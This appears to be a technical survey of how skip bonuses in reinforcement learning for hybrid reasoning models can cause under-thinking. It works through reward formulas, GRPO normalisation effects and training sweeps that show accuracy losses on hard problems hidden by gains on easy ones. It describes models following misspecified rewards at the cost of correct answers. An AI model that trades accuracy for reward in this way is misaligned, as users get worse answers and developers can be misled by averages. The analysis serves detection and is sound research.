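# Under-thinking caused by rewards for skipping reasoning, and how to detect it

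## Reasoning modes, skip bonuses and what under-thinking means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In these steps it tries an approach, checks the result, and sometimes starts again. This text takes time and money to produce, and on many questions it doesn't improve the answer. Developers have therefore built models that can also answer immediately, and some train them with a skip bonus, an extra reward for doing so. A model trained this way might also answer immediately on problems where reasoning would have prevented a mistake.

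### One model, two modes

Reasoning is easy to switch off because of how these models format their output. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a format in which the reasoning sits between an opening and a closing marker, followed by the answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) got such a model to skip its reasoning by filling the block with a sentence saying that the thinking was over. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) left the block empty by forcing the closing marker to come first. A model is in thinking mode when it fills the block and in non-thinking mode when it leaves the block empty.

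The second label means only that the block is empty. A non-thinking answer to a mathematics problem still normally contains a worked solution, often several hundred tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), which can also include reasoning.

A hybrid reasoning model can work in either mode. The Qwen Team made one by fine-tuning a reasoning model on a mixture of examples with full and empty thinking blocks, partly to avoid the cost of running two separate models (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen3 users choose the mode, and when they turn thinking off, the software writes the empty block before the model produces anything (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists hybrid models with an on/off switch, models with a few levels of effort, and models that accept a numerical limit on reasoning tokens.

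Skip bonuses matter most when the model itself chooses whether to reason, a choice that can depend on a single token. In AdaptThink, the model's first token is either the closing marker or an ordinary opening word such as "Alright". *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one line break for thinking and a double line break for skipping, and trains only that token. In both methods, the model chooses after reading the problem but before writing anything. The same network produces both behaviours, and *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) points out that only a few prompt tokens may separate them.

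*When2Think* (2026) treats how much to reason as a separate decision from whether to reason at all. Its model turned thinking on for every problem from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, so the only remaining decision on those problems was how much to reason.

### How training sets the habit

Models learn these habits through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and code by running tests. A correct answer typically gets 1 and a wrong one 0.

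DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in DeepSeek's series, was trained with one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning between the markers, neither of which depended on length. Its responses still grew steadily longer over training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Long reasoning presumably spread because it led to correct answers more often.

The method behind this was GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each against the others. If the G answers in a group earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

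A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely. DeepSeek drew 16 answers per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 wrong, every answer sits exactly at the mean and the group teaches the model nothing.

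A skip bonus changes that last case. It raises the reward for answers in non-thinking mode, either all of them or only the correct ones. On a problem that both modes always solve, non-thinking answers now score above the group mean and thinking answers below it, so training pushes the model toward skipping. The developer wants this on that problem, but the update affects the whole network, so the model may also skip reasoning on problems that only look similar.

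### What skipping saves and what it costs

Developers reward models for skipping reasoning mainly to save money. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that thinking models often use hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions. The operator pays for each token while the user waits. In *AdaCoT*, Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained a model with one penalty for reasoning on queries labelled as not needing it and another for skipping reasoning on queries labelled as needing it. On a test set of production traffic, the model reasoned on as few as 3.18% of queries, and the average response shrank by 69%.

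Skipping some of the reasoning also reduced accuracy. Across 15 public benchmarks, a version that always reasoned averaged 65.0%, and one that never reasoned averaged 47.7%. Four versions that chose when to reason did so on between 43% and 68% of the problems and averaged between 59.7% and 64.4%. Many developers would accept that loss in exchange for less reasoning, but an average doesn't show which problems the lost points came from, and a reasoning rate of 3.18% is harmless only if nearly all requests are easy.

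Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot study comparing the two modes by problem difficulty. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model with seven billion parameters, on MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems in five levels of difficulty. For each problem they drew 16 responses with thinking and 16 without, with a generous limit of 16,000 tokens. The two modes were about equally accurate on levels 1 to 3, and skipping was slightly ahead on level 1, but it was less accurate on levels 4 and 5. Even so, thinking raised the pass rate for fewer than half of the problems on levels 1 to 4.

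Zhang and colleagues also give the same model's overall results in each mode on three sets of problems, from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) up to AIME:

| Problem set | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, non-thinking | Average tokens, thinking | Average tokens, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 85.1% | 682 | 283 |
| MATH500 | 90.2% | 80.6% | 3,674 | 697 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 24.2% | 10,306 | 1,929 |

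Skipping reasoning lowered accuracy on MATH500 by almost ten points overall. Three of the five difficulty levels showed little or no loss, so the two hardest must account for nearly all of it. A model that skipped reasoning only on the easier levels would save a lot of computation and lose almost no accuracy, which is the reason for letting it choose.

The boundary depends on the model, though. The 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 79.0% to 69.8% even on GSM8K when it skipped reasoning. Skipping also lowers accuracy outside mathematics. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the 7B model dropped from 63.4% to 51.2%.

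Newer models show a similar split in mathematics. Ning and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B in both modes. On MATH500 it scored 85.0% with thinking and 86.8% without, while on AIME 2025 it scored 70.0% and 53.3%. The AIME gap is five problems out of 30. The non-thinking answers on AIME averaged 12,800 tokens, so they probably contained a good deal of reasoning outside the empty thinking block. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model did much worse with thinking (21.6%) than without (35.9%). A wrong answer given without reasoning therefore does not prove that the model should have reasoned.

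On other tasks, reasoning makes a large difference. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests cooperation by putting models in teams whose members hold different information and must take the right actions on a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, in 30.6% with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens, and in 59.7% with no cap. Compared with thinking off, capped reasoning reduced timeouts from 75 to 41 but increased wrong actions from 97 to 109. Relative to uncapped reasoning, the cap lowered the success rate by about three quarters as much as turning thinking off did.

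### Two meanings of "underthinking"

The literature uses "underthinking" for two different failings. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model that reasons at length but keeps jumping from one line of thought to another, abandoning promising ones too early. In one example, the model's first idea, complete after 411 tokens, would have led to the right answer, but the model dropped it, wrote about 7,270 more tokens, and ended with a guess. The underthinking score is the share of a wrong response that comes after its first workable idea, here 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. In the two models studied most closely, wrong responses were on average 225% longer than correct ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps this meaning and counts the thoughts in a response that stop before a set length.

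The other meaning of under-thinking is closer to the everyday one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to models that reason abnormally briefly, or not at all, when the task needs reasoning. *OptimalThinkingBench* tests for under-thinking in this sense, with problems on which a lack of thinking hurts performance.

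A skip bonus acts on whether the model reasons at all, so under-thinking here means skipped or shortened reasoning. A monitor built to catch thought-jumping, which produces long, rambling wrong answers, would miss this kind of under-thinking, because its wrong answers are short and may look tidy.

### When a skipped problem counts

For a given model and problem, let p_N be the probability of a correct answer in non-thinking mode and p_T the probability in thinking mode. The model under-thinks if it skips thinking when p_T is higher than p_N. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines over-thinking, the opposite error, as using extra thought tokens that don't improve performance.

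Both probabilities depend on the model, so a label such as "level 5" or "olympiad problem" cannot establish whether a problem is hard for a given model. Kim and colleagues therefore use no outside labels and treat a problem as hard for a model when it succeeds more reliably with long reasoning than with a direct answer.

A wrong answer after skipping is therefore under-thinking only if reasoning would have raised the chance of success. If p_N and p_T are both 0.05, the problem is too hard for the model in either mode, and skipping at least saved tokens. If both are 0.9, the model was unlucky. A model that skips when p_N is 0.4 and p_T is 0.9 has under-thought even if its answer is right.

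Chance also makes any single comparison unreliable. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem in both modes, one run in each will give "wrong without reasoning, right with it" a quarter of the time, even though reasoning makes no difference. Repeated sampling reduces this noise only slowly. With 16 samples per mode, as in the AdaptThink pilot, the estimated solve rate for a problem near 50% still has a standard error of about 12 percentage points in each mode. Averages over hundreds of problems are much more reliable than the result for any one problem.

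A clear gap between p_T and p_N does not show that the skip bonus caused it. A model may skip reasoning badly for other reasons, such as the examples in its earlier training, so attributing the habit to the bonus requires a comparison with the same training without it. Some losses may also be acceptable to the developer. If skipping lowers p from 0.90 to 0.88 and saves four fifths of the tokens, it may well be worth it, but few developers would accept a drop to 0.30. The size of the bonus determines how far p can fall before skipping stops earning more reward than thinking, whether or not the developer intended that limit.

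The reward values imply where skipping should start to do harm, and training runs with larger and smaller bonuses test that prediction. Evidence on whether anyone could notice the harm comes from studies of how well models judge difficulty before they reason, comparisons of the same problem run in both modes, and results from benchmarks and deployed systems.

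## When the reward makes skipping pay better than thinking

Reinforcement learning moves a model toward whichever mode earns more reward on average. A mode's average reward depends on how often its answers are right and on the rewards the developer sets for right and wrong answers in that mode. From those rewards, we can calculate how much accuracy a model can lose by skipping reasoning and still earn more reward than it would by thinking.

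### The break-even point

Suppose a thinking answer earns a when it is right and b when it is wrong, while a non-thinking answer earns c when right and d when wrong. The average rewards on a problem are then

thinking: b + (a − b) × p_T

skipping: d + (c − d) × p_N

As long as a right non-thinking answer pays more than a wrong one, skipping earns more when

p_N > [(b − d) + (a − b) × p_T] / (c − d)

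The right-hand side is the break-even point. If the reward in both modes is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the break-even point equals p_T, so skipping yields more reward on average only when it is more accurate than thinking. The tolerated loss is p_T minus the break-even point, which is the largest drop in accuracy at which skipping still yields as much reward as thinking.

Many schemes leave thinking at 1 and 0 and change only the non-thinking payoffs. Write s for the extra reward on a right non-thinking answer and w for the extra penalty on a wrong one. Then

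tolerated loss = [s × p_T − w × (1 − p_T)] / (1 + s + w)

When this number is negative, skipping gets more reward only if it is more accurate than thinking by at least that much. On a problem that the model always solves when it thinks, a penalty for wrong answers can reduce the tolerated loss but cannot eliminate it.

### AutoThink's four payoffs

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, describe a method called AutoThink that trains a reasoning model to choose its own mode. Its basic reward pays extra for right answers without thinking and takes something away for wrong ones:

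| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | +1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | +2 | −1 |

Let p_T be the model's accuracy on a problem when it thinks, and p_N its accuracy when it skips thinking. The average reward is p_T for thinking and 3p_N − 1 for skipping, so skipping gets the higher reward when p_N exceeds (1 + p_T)/3. For example, if p_T = 0.95 and p_N = 0.70, the average reward is 1.10 for skipping and 0.95 for thinking. A model that maximizes this reward will skip thinking on such problems, and its error rate on them will rise from 5% to 30%.

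Skipping can be less accurate than thinking by up to (2p_T − 1)/3 before it earns less reward. This margin is 33 percentage points when thinking always works, 17 points at p_T = 0.75 and zero at p_T = 0.5. Below p_T = 0.5, skipping must be more accurate than thinking to earn more reward. At p_T = 0.2, for example, p_N must be above 0.4, twice the accuracy of thinking. If both modes succeed 20% of the time, thinking earns 0.2 on average and skipping earns −0.4, so the reward favours long reasoning that does not help. The same four reward values can therefore encourage under-thinking on fairly easy problems and over-thinking on very hard ones.

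Measured accuracies show both effects. Before training, Tu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with its standard prompt and with a prompt that suppresses thinking. Because the average reward is a straight-line function of accuracy, a problem set's average accuracies are enough to compare always thinking with always skipping:

| Problem set | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, non-thinking | Break-even point | Reward, thinking | Reward, skipping |
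|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.1% | 70.4% | 61.0% | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Olympiad problems | 43.7% | 33.1% | 47.9% | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% | 15.8% | 42.5% | 0.28 | −0.53 |
| Minerva (university science) | 26.0% | 19.1% | 42.0% | 0.26 | −0.43 |

Thinking adds about 13 points on both MATH and AMC, yet skipping earns more reward on MATH while thinking earns more on AMC. Minerva has the smallest gain from thinking, 7 points, but thinking still earns clearly more reward there. So which option earns more depends mostly on how often the model succeeds at all, which is only loosely related to how much reasoning helps.

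AutoThink does not apply these payoffs from the start, because the model might settle into a single mode before it has learned to use both. A first stage adjusts them according to the share of thinking answers in each training batch, z. If z is above one half, let u = 2(z − 0.5); if it is below, let v = 2(0.5 − z); otherwise each is zero. A thinking answer then earns 1 − u when right and −u when wrong, and a non-thinking answer earns 2 − 2v or −1 − v. The break-even point becomes

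(1 + v − u + p_T) / (3 − v)

For a problem with p_T = 0.95, that is 0.48 in a batch where three quarters of the answers used thinking, and 0.98 in a batch where only one quarter did. The tolerated loss on the same problem changes from 47 points to less than zero because of how many answers in the batch used thinking. This may be a reasonable way to keep both modes in use, but during this stage the reward is a poor guide to when reasoning is worthwhile.

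The second stage returns to the plain payoffs. A third stage adds a small length term, which lowers the reward by about 0.05 for a right answer one standard deviation longer than average and raises it by about as much for a wrong one. This hardly moves the break-even point, because the payoffs differ by whole points.

### AdaptThink's fixed bonus

Zhang and colleagues began with a constraint. They wanted the model to skip as often as possible while staying at least as accurate, on average, as it was before training. Let skip be 1 for a non-thinking answer and 0 for a thinking one, R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_ref be the original model's score on the same problem. The aim is to

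maximise E[skip], subject to E[R] ≥ E[R_ref]

where E means the average over problems and answers. A common way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective with a weight λ:

maximise E[skip + λ(R − R_ref)]

Dividing by λ does not change which behaviour is best. With δ = 1/λ, the objective becomes

maximise E[δ × skip + R − R_ref]

The last term, R_ref, is the same whichever mode the model picks, and Zhang and colleagues estimate it beforehand from 16 answers per problem. Thinking therefore scores p_T − R_ref and skipping scores δ + p_N − R_ref. Skipping scores higher when p_T − p_N is less than δ, so the tolerated loss in accuracy is δ on every problem, easy or hard. Zhang and colleagues add that skipping must also come within δ of the original model's accuracy, which matters if training has damaged the thinking mode.

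Their main runs set δ to 0.05, which corresponds to λ = 20, or one point of accuracy for every 20 points of skip rate. This five-point limit is easy to state and far stricter than AutoThink's limit on easy problems.

The original constraint ruled out any fall in average accuracy, but the derived objective, with its fixed λ, only penalizes one. Suppose thinking were four points more accurate on every problem. Skipping it every time would break the constraint but still raise the objective, because the 0.05 bonus for skipping exceeds the 0.04 loss in accuracy. A method that enforced the constraint would keep raising λ until accuracy recovered. AdaptThink keeps λ fixed, and Zhang and colleagues treat δ as a way to adjust the balance between efficiency and accuracy.

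The bonus also goes to wrong answers. If a model solves a problem once in 25 attempts by thinking and never by skipping, thinking earns 0.04 on average and skipping earns 0.05. A five-point limit therefore allows the model to lose every success it has on this problem. Reinforcement learning needs those rare successes to improve the model on hard problems.

### Paying only for right answers, or charging for omitted reasoning

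A developer can avoid rewarding failure by giving the bonus only for correct answers. With s = δ and w = 0, the tolerated loss becomes p_T × δ/(1 + δ), which approaches zero as the problem gets harder. For the problem that thinking solves once in 25 attempts, the tolerated loss with a bonus of 0.05 is now about 0.2 percentage points.

*When2Think* uses a version of this in which thinking answers can earn part of the bonus too. A right answer earns 1 + λδ, where δ is again 0.05 but λ is now a multiplier for the individual answer, unrelated to AdaptThink's λ. It equals 1 for a non-thinking answer. For a thinking answer it is

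λ = exp(−α × tokens used / average tokens)

α is 0.9 times the original model's success rate on that problem, and the average is the original model's typical length on it. The method also subtracts α from every reward, which affects both modes equally. Skipping gets a higher expected reward when p_N exceeds p_T × (1 + λδ)/(1 + δ), with λ averaged over the correct answers that used thinking.

On a problem the original model always solved, a correct thinking answer of average length has λ = 0.41 and gets a reward of 1.02, compared with 1.05 for skipping. On a problem it almost never solved, λ is close to 1 and a right answer gets nearly the same reward in either mode. The reward advantage of skipping shrinks as problems get harder, and the tolerated loss always stays below five points.

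Lou and colleagues took a different route in AdaCoT and charged for the wrong choice of mode directly:

R = R_base − α₁ × (reasoning omitted) − α₂ × (reasoning overused) − γ × (format error)

Each bracket is 1 if the fault occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, a 15-billion-parameter auxiliary model labeled every query as needing reasoning or not, using written principles about complexity, expected depth and subject. It labeled about 40% of the reinforcement learning queries as needing reasoning. Lou and colleagues preferred labels because it is hard to know how much reasoning would have improved an answer, especially on subjective tasks.

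If the base reward runs from 0 to 1, the penalties can be read as differences in accuracy. On a query labelled as needing reasoning, skipping gets more reward than thinking only if it is more accurate by more than α₁. On a query labelled as not needing reasoning, skipping gets more reward as long as it is less accurate by less than α₂. Lou and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.3 for each. With α₂ = 0.3, if the auxiliary model mislabels a hard query as easy, skipping can lose up to 30 points of accuracy and still be favoured, and no setting of α₁ prevents this. When a hard query is labelled correctly, the reward penalises skipping even if the answer happens to be right, which no bonus does.

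The table compares the tolerated loss in accuracy, in points, on three problems of increasing difficulty. It assumes that in *When2Think* the thinking answers have average length and the original model's success rate equals p_T.

| Scheme | p_T = 0.95 | p_T = 0.50 | p_T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, plain payoffs | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| When2Think, δ = 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.9 | about 0 |
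| AdaCoT, labelled "no reasoning needed", α₂ = 0.3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| AdaCoT, labelled "reasoning needed", α₁ = 0.2 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

### RPO's multiplier cancels out

All of these figures come from raw rewards. Training algorithms usually rescale rewards before using them, which can change or remove the penalty for skipping. Root-token policy optimization (RPO), in which Kim and colleagues train only the token that selects the mode, is a clear example.

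RPO draws 16 answers to each problem, forcing eight into each mode. Each answer's reward is the number of correct answers in its own mode. For non-thinking answers, the method multiplies that number by 1 + 1/16, or 1.0625, as a mild preference for saving computation. Taken at face value, this gives skipping the higher reward whenever accuracy without thinking (p_N) exceeds p_T/1.0625, where p_T is accuracy with thinking. Skipping can therefore be favored even when it lowers accuracy, but by at most 6 points.

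RPO then standardises the rewards for each mode separately. It pools them across all the problems in the batch, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The skip bonus multiplier raises every non-thinking reward by 6.25%, along with the mean and standard deviation of those rewards. By the published formulas, the bonus therefore cancels out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

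The standardisation also removes the direct comparison between the modes. What remains is how well each mode did on this problem relative to how the same mode did on the rest of the batch. A made-up batch of three problems shows the consequence:

| Problem | Right by thinking, of 8 | Right by skipping, of 8 | Advantage, thinking | Advantage, skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
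| B | 8 | 3 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| C | 5 | 3 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

Thinking is more accurate than skipping on all three problems, but skipping has the higher advantage on A and C. A model that starts out evenly split between the two modes therefore moves toward skipping on both problems and loses 25 points on each. Skipping has the higher advantage on C only because thinking did unusually badly there. The break-even point for one problem now depends on which other problems are in its batch.

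Kim and colleagues pooled rewards across problems because all eight answers in a mode earn the same reward on a given problem, so standardising within the problem would leave no differences to learn from. They state that the scheme assumes a mix of difficulties, and they build the training set from equal numbers of easy and hard problems. With such a mix, the relative scores can still teach the model to sort problems, but how often it skips reasoning then depends on the mix, and no number in the reward limits the loss.

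### When the model cannot tell problems apart

A limit such as AdaptThink's five points applies to each problem separately only if the model can tell the problems apart when it chooses a mode. If two problems look the same at that point, the model will skip thinking on both or neither, depending on the average reward over the two.

Suppose a model cannot tell the problems in a class apart. On 80% of them, it is always right whether or not it thinks. On the other 20%, its accuracy is 0.2 without thinking (p_N) and 0.9 with thinking (p_T). Always thinking gives an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and always skipping gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. Skipping therefore lowers accuracy by 14 points on average and by 70 points on the hard problems. With a flat bonus of 0.15 for skipping, it still earns the higher average reward, 0.84 + 0.15 = 0.99 compared with 0.98 for thinking.

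With the same bonus, a model that could recognise the hard problems would skip reasoning only on the easy ones. Its accuracy would stay at 0.98, and its average reward would be 1.10, higher than from always reasoning or always skipping. The bonus would have to exceed 0.70 before such a model skipped reasoning on the hard problems too. The same bonus can therefore be harmless or very damaging, depending on whether the model can tell from the question how hard the problem is.

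If a share h of the class is hard and thinking raises accuracy by g on those problems, a flat bonus of δ for skipping gives skipping a higher average reward than thinking when h × g is less than δ. With g = 0.7, AdaptThink's bonus of 0.05 does this when less than about 7% of the class is hard. Under AutoThink's rewards, the threshold is 43%, even with the −1 for wrong answers.

Recognizing some of the hard problems helps, but how much depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose the model can spot half of the hard problems and never mistakes an easy one for hard. Of the problems it doesn't identify as hard, 11% are hard, and skipping reasoning on this group lowers accuracy there by 7.8 points on average. With a bonus of 0.15, the model skips the whole group, and overall accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.91. With a bonus of 0.05, it thinks about every problem, so accuracy stays at 0.98 but no reasoning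 is saved. Better recognition makes a given bonus safer, but a developer who relies on it needs evidence that the model can recognize hard problems. Kim and colleagues found only a weak relation between the model's inclination to skip and its chance of being right.

Kim and colleagues also give an example of a hard problem that looks easy. Asked how many distinct arrangements the letters of MISSISSIPPI have, a trained model skipped reasoning and answered 11!, which would be correct if all eleven letters were different. With thinking on, it divided to account for the repeated letters and got the right answer, 34,650. *When2Think* uses the term "efficiency tax" for the accuracy a model loses on hard problems when training cuts its computation.

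Early in training, a model may be almost unable to choose the right mode for each problem. Tu and colleagues used a prompt that made their untrained model switch unpredictably between modes, and its skip rate showed no clear trend across eight levels of difficulty. The reward then pushes the model toward the same mode on every problem. Averaged over the five sets in the AutoThink table, the reward is 0.49 for thinking and 0.12 for skipping, so the model should drift toward thinking everywhere. Tu and colleagues saw this drift when they trained with the plain rewards alone.

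### What GRPO's normalisation does to a small bonus

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which causes trouble when every answer is right, because the answers' rewards then differ only by the skip bonus.

Suppose a model gives eight right answers, four with thinking and four without, and each non-thinking answer earns a bonus of δ. The rewards are 1 and 1 + δ, so the mean is 1 + δ/2 and the standard deviation is δ/2. Each non-thinking answer has an advantage of (δ/2)/(δ/2) = +1, and each thinking answer has −1. Because δ cancels out, bonuses of 0.001, 0.05 and 1 all give the same advantages. If only one of the eight answers skipped thinking, it would get about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, regardless of the size of the bonus.

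One might hope that the developer's price would reassert itself on problems where skipping sometimes fails. It does so only weakly. Let p_T be 1, p_N be 0.9 and the flat bonus be 0.05. Thinking earns 1.00 and skipping 0.95, so by the raw rewards the model should think. With four answers in each mode, the possible groups are these:

| Right answers among the four non-thinking ones | Chance | Average advantage of skipping |
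|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | +1.00 |
| 3 | 29.2% | −0.31 |
| 2 | 4.9% | −0.54 |
| 1 | 0.4% | −0.75 |
| 0 | 0.01% | −1.00 |

The average advantage of skipping, weighted by how often each group occurs, is about +0.54, so GRPO pushes the model toward skipping even though the bonus is only half as large as the loss. This happens because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. In most groups no answer fails, so the spread is small and the division scales the tiny bonus up to full size. When an answer does fail, the spread is large and the division shrinks the signal.

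Repeating the calculation for other values of p_N gives an effective break-even point of about 0.74, compared with 0.95 under the raw rewards. Skipping can therefore lower accuracy by 26 points, instead of 5, before thinking becomes the better choice. Making the bonus smaller barely helps, because the break-even point rises only to about 0.75 as δ approaches zero. With no bonus, it jumps to 1. Groups of 16 reduce the distortion because eight non-thinking answers are less likely to all be correct, but skipping is still favored at p_N = 0.9.

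The effect is worse when the model is poor at recognizing difficulty. In a group split evenly between the modes, the average advantage of skipping is never below −1. If both modes always solve 80% of the problems in a class, the groups for those problems add 0.8 to the overall average, and the hard 20% can subtract at most 0.2. A model that cannot tell the problems apart will therefore move toward skipping under any positive bonus. Without the division, a bonus of 0.05 would have been too small to outweigh the 14-point average loss.

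How far this applies depends on the algorithm. AdaptThink does not divide by a standard deviation, so its bonus keeps its intended size. If every answer is right and the original model was always right too, the advantages are 0.05 with the bonus and 0 without it. *When2Think* divides by a standard deviation taken across different problems. Some of those answers are right and some wrong, so the standard deviation stays large and the bonus stays small relative to the reward for correctness. This assumes that each set of rewards it standardises contains both modes, since otherwise much of the bonus would cancel, as it does in RPO.

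AutoThink trains with GRPO. If it divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, evenly split groups of eight would move its break-even point at p_T = 1 from 0.67 to about 0.61. Rescaling changes its payoffs less because they are already far apart. The distortion is worst for the small bonuses that a cautious developer would choose.

### Accepted trades, wrong prices and bad generalisation

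The break-even point helps explain why a trained model might skip thinking on a problem where thinking would have worked better. For example, thinking might succeed 90% of the time on each of three problems.

In the first case, p_N is 0.87 and the model is trained with AdaptThink's bonus of 0.05. Skipping earns 0.92 and thinking earns 0.90, so the model skips and loses three points of accuracy. This is under-thinking by the definition used here, but the developer had agreed to lose up to five points, so one can object only to the developer's priorities.

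In the second case, p_N is 0.70 and the reward is AutoThink's. Skipping has an expected reward of 1.10 and thinking has 0.90, so the model is again choosing the option with the higher reward. But Tu and colleagues say they want explicit reasoning only when necessary, and a 20-point gain from reasoning seems to qualify. Here the incentive is wrong. More training will not correct it, and a model that judged difficulty perfectly would still skip. The developer has to change the rewards, or the normalisation if that is what moved the break-even point.

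In the third case, p_N is 0.20, and neither scheme rewards skipping more than thinking. Skipping earns 0.25 under AdaptThink and −0.40 under AutoThink, while thinking earns 0.90. If the model skips anyway, it is probably applying a rule learned from other problems too broadly. The problem may resemble easy ones from training, or it may come from a subject in which the model never faced the reward. If it resembles easy ones, lowering the bonus can help by reducing the reward for skipping that whole class of problems. If it comes from a new subject, the developer needs training problems from that subject or some other way to make the model think there.

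The model follows the reward both when the developer has accepted lower accuracy in exchange for less reasoning and when the developer has set the reward for skipping too high by mistake, so telling these cases apart requires knowing what the developer intended. Bad generalisation can be measured, because the model skips even though p_N is below the break-even point. An evaluator needs the success rates on the problem with and without reasoning, and the reward as the training algorithm actually applied it, after any rescaling.

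## Training experiments that raise the bonus for skipping

To find out whether a skip bonus causes under-thinking, a developer can train the same model several times, changing only the size of the bonus, and see where accuracy falls. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this with AdaptThink. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using six values of the bonus δ. These values ranged from 0 to 0.1, so the bonus could offset an accuracy loss of zero to ten points.

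### Six bonuses, one small model

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K skip rate | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 skip rate | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, thinking | 79.0% | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Before training, non-thinking | 69.8% | 100% | 67.2% | 100% | 14.0% | 100% |
| δ = 0 | 84.6% | 70.4% | 86.0% | 50.0% | 34.8% | 0.2% |
| δ = 0.01 | 82.4% | 55.6% | 82.4% | 67.0% | 32.5% | 19.8% |
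| δ = 0.02 | 83.1% | 75.7% | 83.4% | 62.6% | 31.3% | 21.3% |
| δ = 0.05 | 83.1% | 86.9% | 82.0% | 76.8% | 31.0% | 40.4% |
| δ = 0.075 | 83.2% | 71.8% | 80.2% | 84.2% | 29.2% | 64.2% |
| δ = 0.1 | 82.5% | 91.7% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 26.7% | 83.5% |

When rewarded only for correctness, with no bonus for skipping, the model still skipped reasoning on most of GSM8K and half of MATH500, but almost never on AIME. It skipped often on AIME only after Zhang and colleagues added the bonus, and once the bonus reached δ = 0.1, it answered five out of six AIME attempts without thinking.

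Between δ = 0 and δ = 0.1, accuracy fell by 8.1 points on AIME, 7.8 on MATH500 and 2.1 on GSM8K. The AIME loss is the most serious because the model's accuracy there was already low at δ = 0. Its number of correct answers fell by 23% on AIME, compared with 9% on MATH500 and 2.5% on GSM8K.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 8.1 points is about two and a half problems. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem, which keeps the sampling error on that difference to 3 points at most. AIME accuracy also fell with every increase in δ, and six unrelated results would appear in that order by chance only once in 720 times. The MATH500 result is stronger evidence in one respect, because its 7.8 points are 39 problems out of 500, or about three standard errors. The GSM8K drop is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance.

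Zhang and colleagues give one result for each δ, so none of this accounts for differences between training runs. Those differences may be large. The GSM8K skip rate fell from 70.4% to 55.6% when δ rose from 0 to 0.01, and fell again between 0.05 and 0.075, even though a larger bonus increases the reward for skipping.

The losses roughly match what the reward allowed. Compared with δ = 0, the model trained at δ = 0.1 lost less than ten points on every set, and the one trained at δ = 0.05 lost at most four. At δ = 0.01 the losses were 2 to 4 points, more than the one point allowed, but errors of that size are expected with so few problems. Losses on individual problems could be much larger, but Zhang and colleagues report only set averages for the sweep.

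The AIME loss would probably have been larger if the non-thinking answers had stayed as they were before training, when they averaged 2,190 tokens and 14.0% were correct. At δ = 0.1, AIME answers averaged 5,301 tokens across both modes. Even if every thinking answer had used the full 16,000-token limit, the non-thinking answers would still have averaged at least 3,100 tokens, so some of the reasoning may have moved outside the thinking block.

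### Gains that hide losses

At δ = 0.1, the average change from the model before training was only −0.5 points, with a gain of 3.5 points on GSM8K and losses of 2.4 on MATH500 and 2.7 on AIME. This average weights the three sets equally, but GSM8K supplies 1,319 of the 1,849 problems. Weighting each problem equally gives a gain of 1.8 points. A developer who tested on a realistic mixture of mostly easy questions could therefore conclude that the bonus had improved the model.

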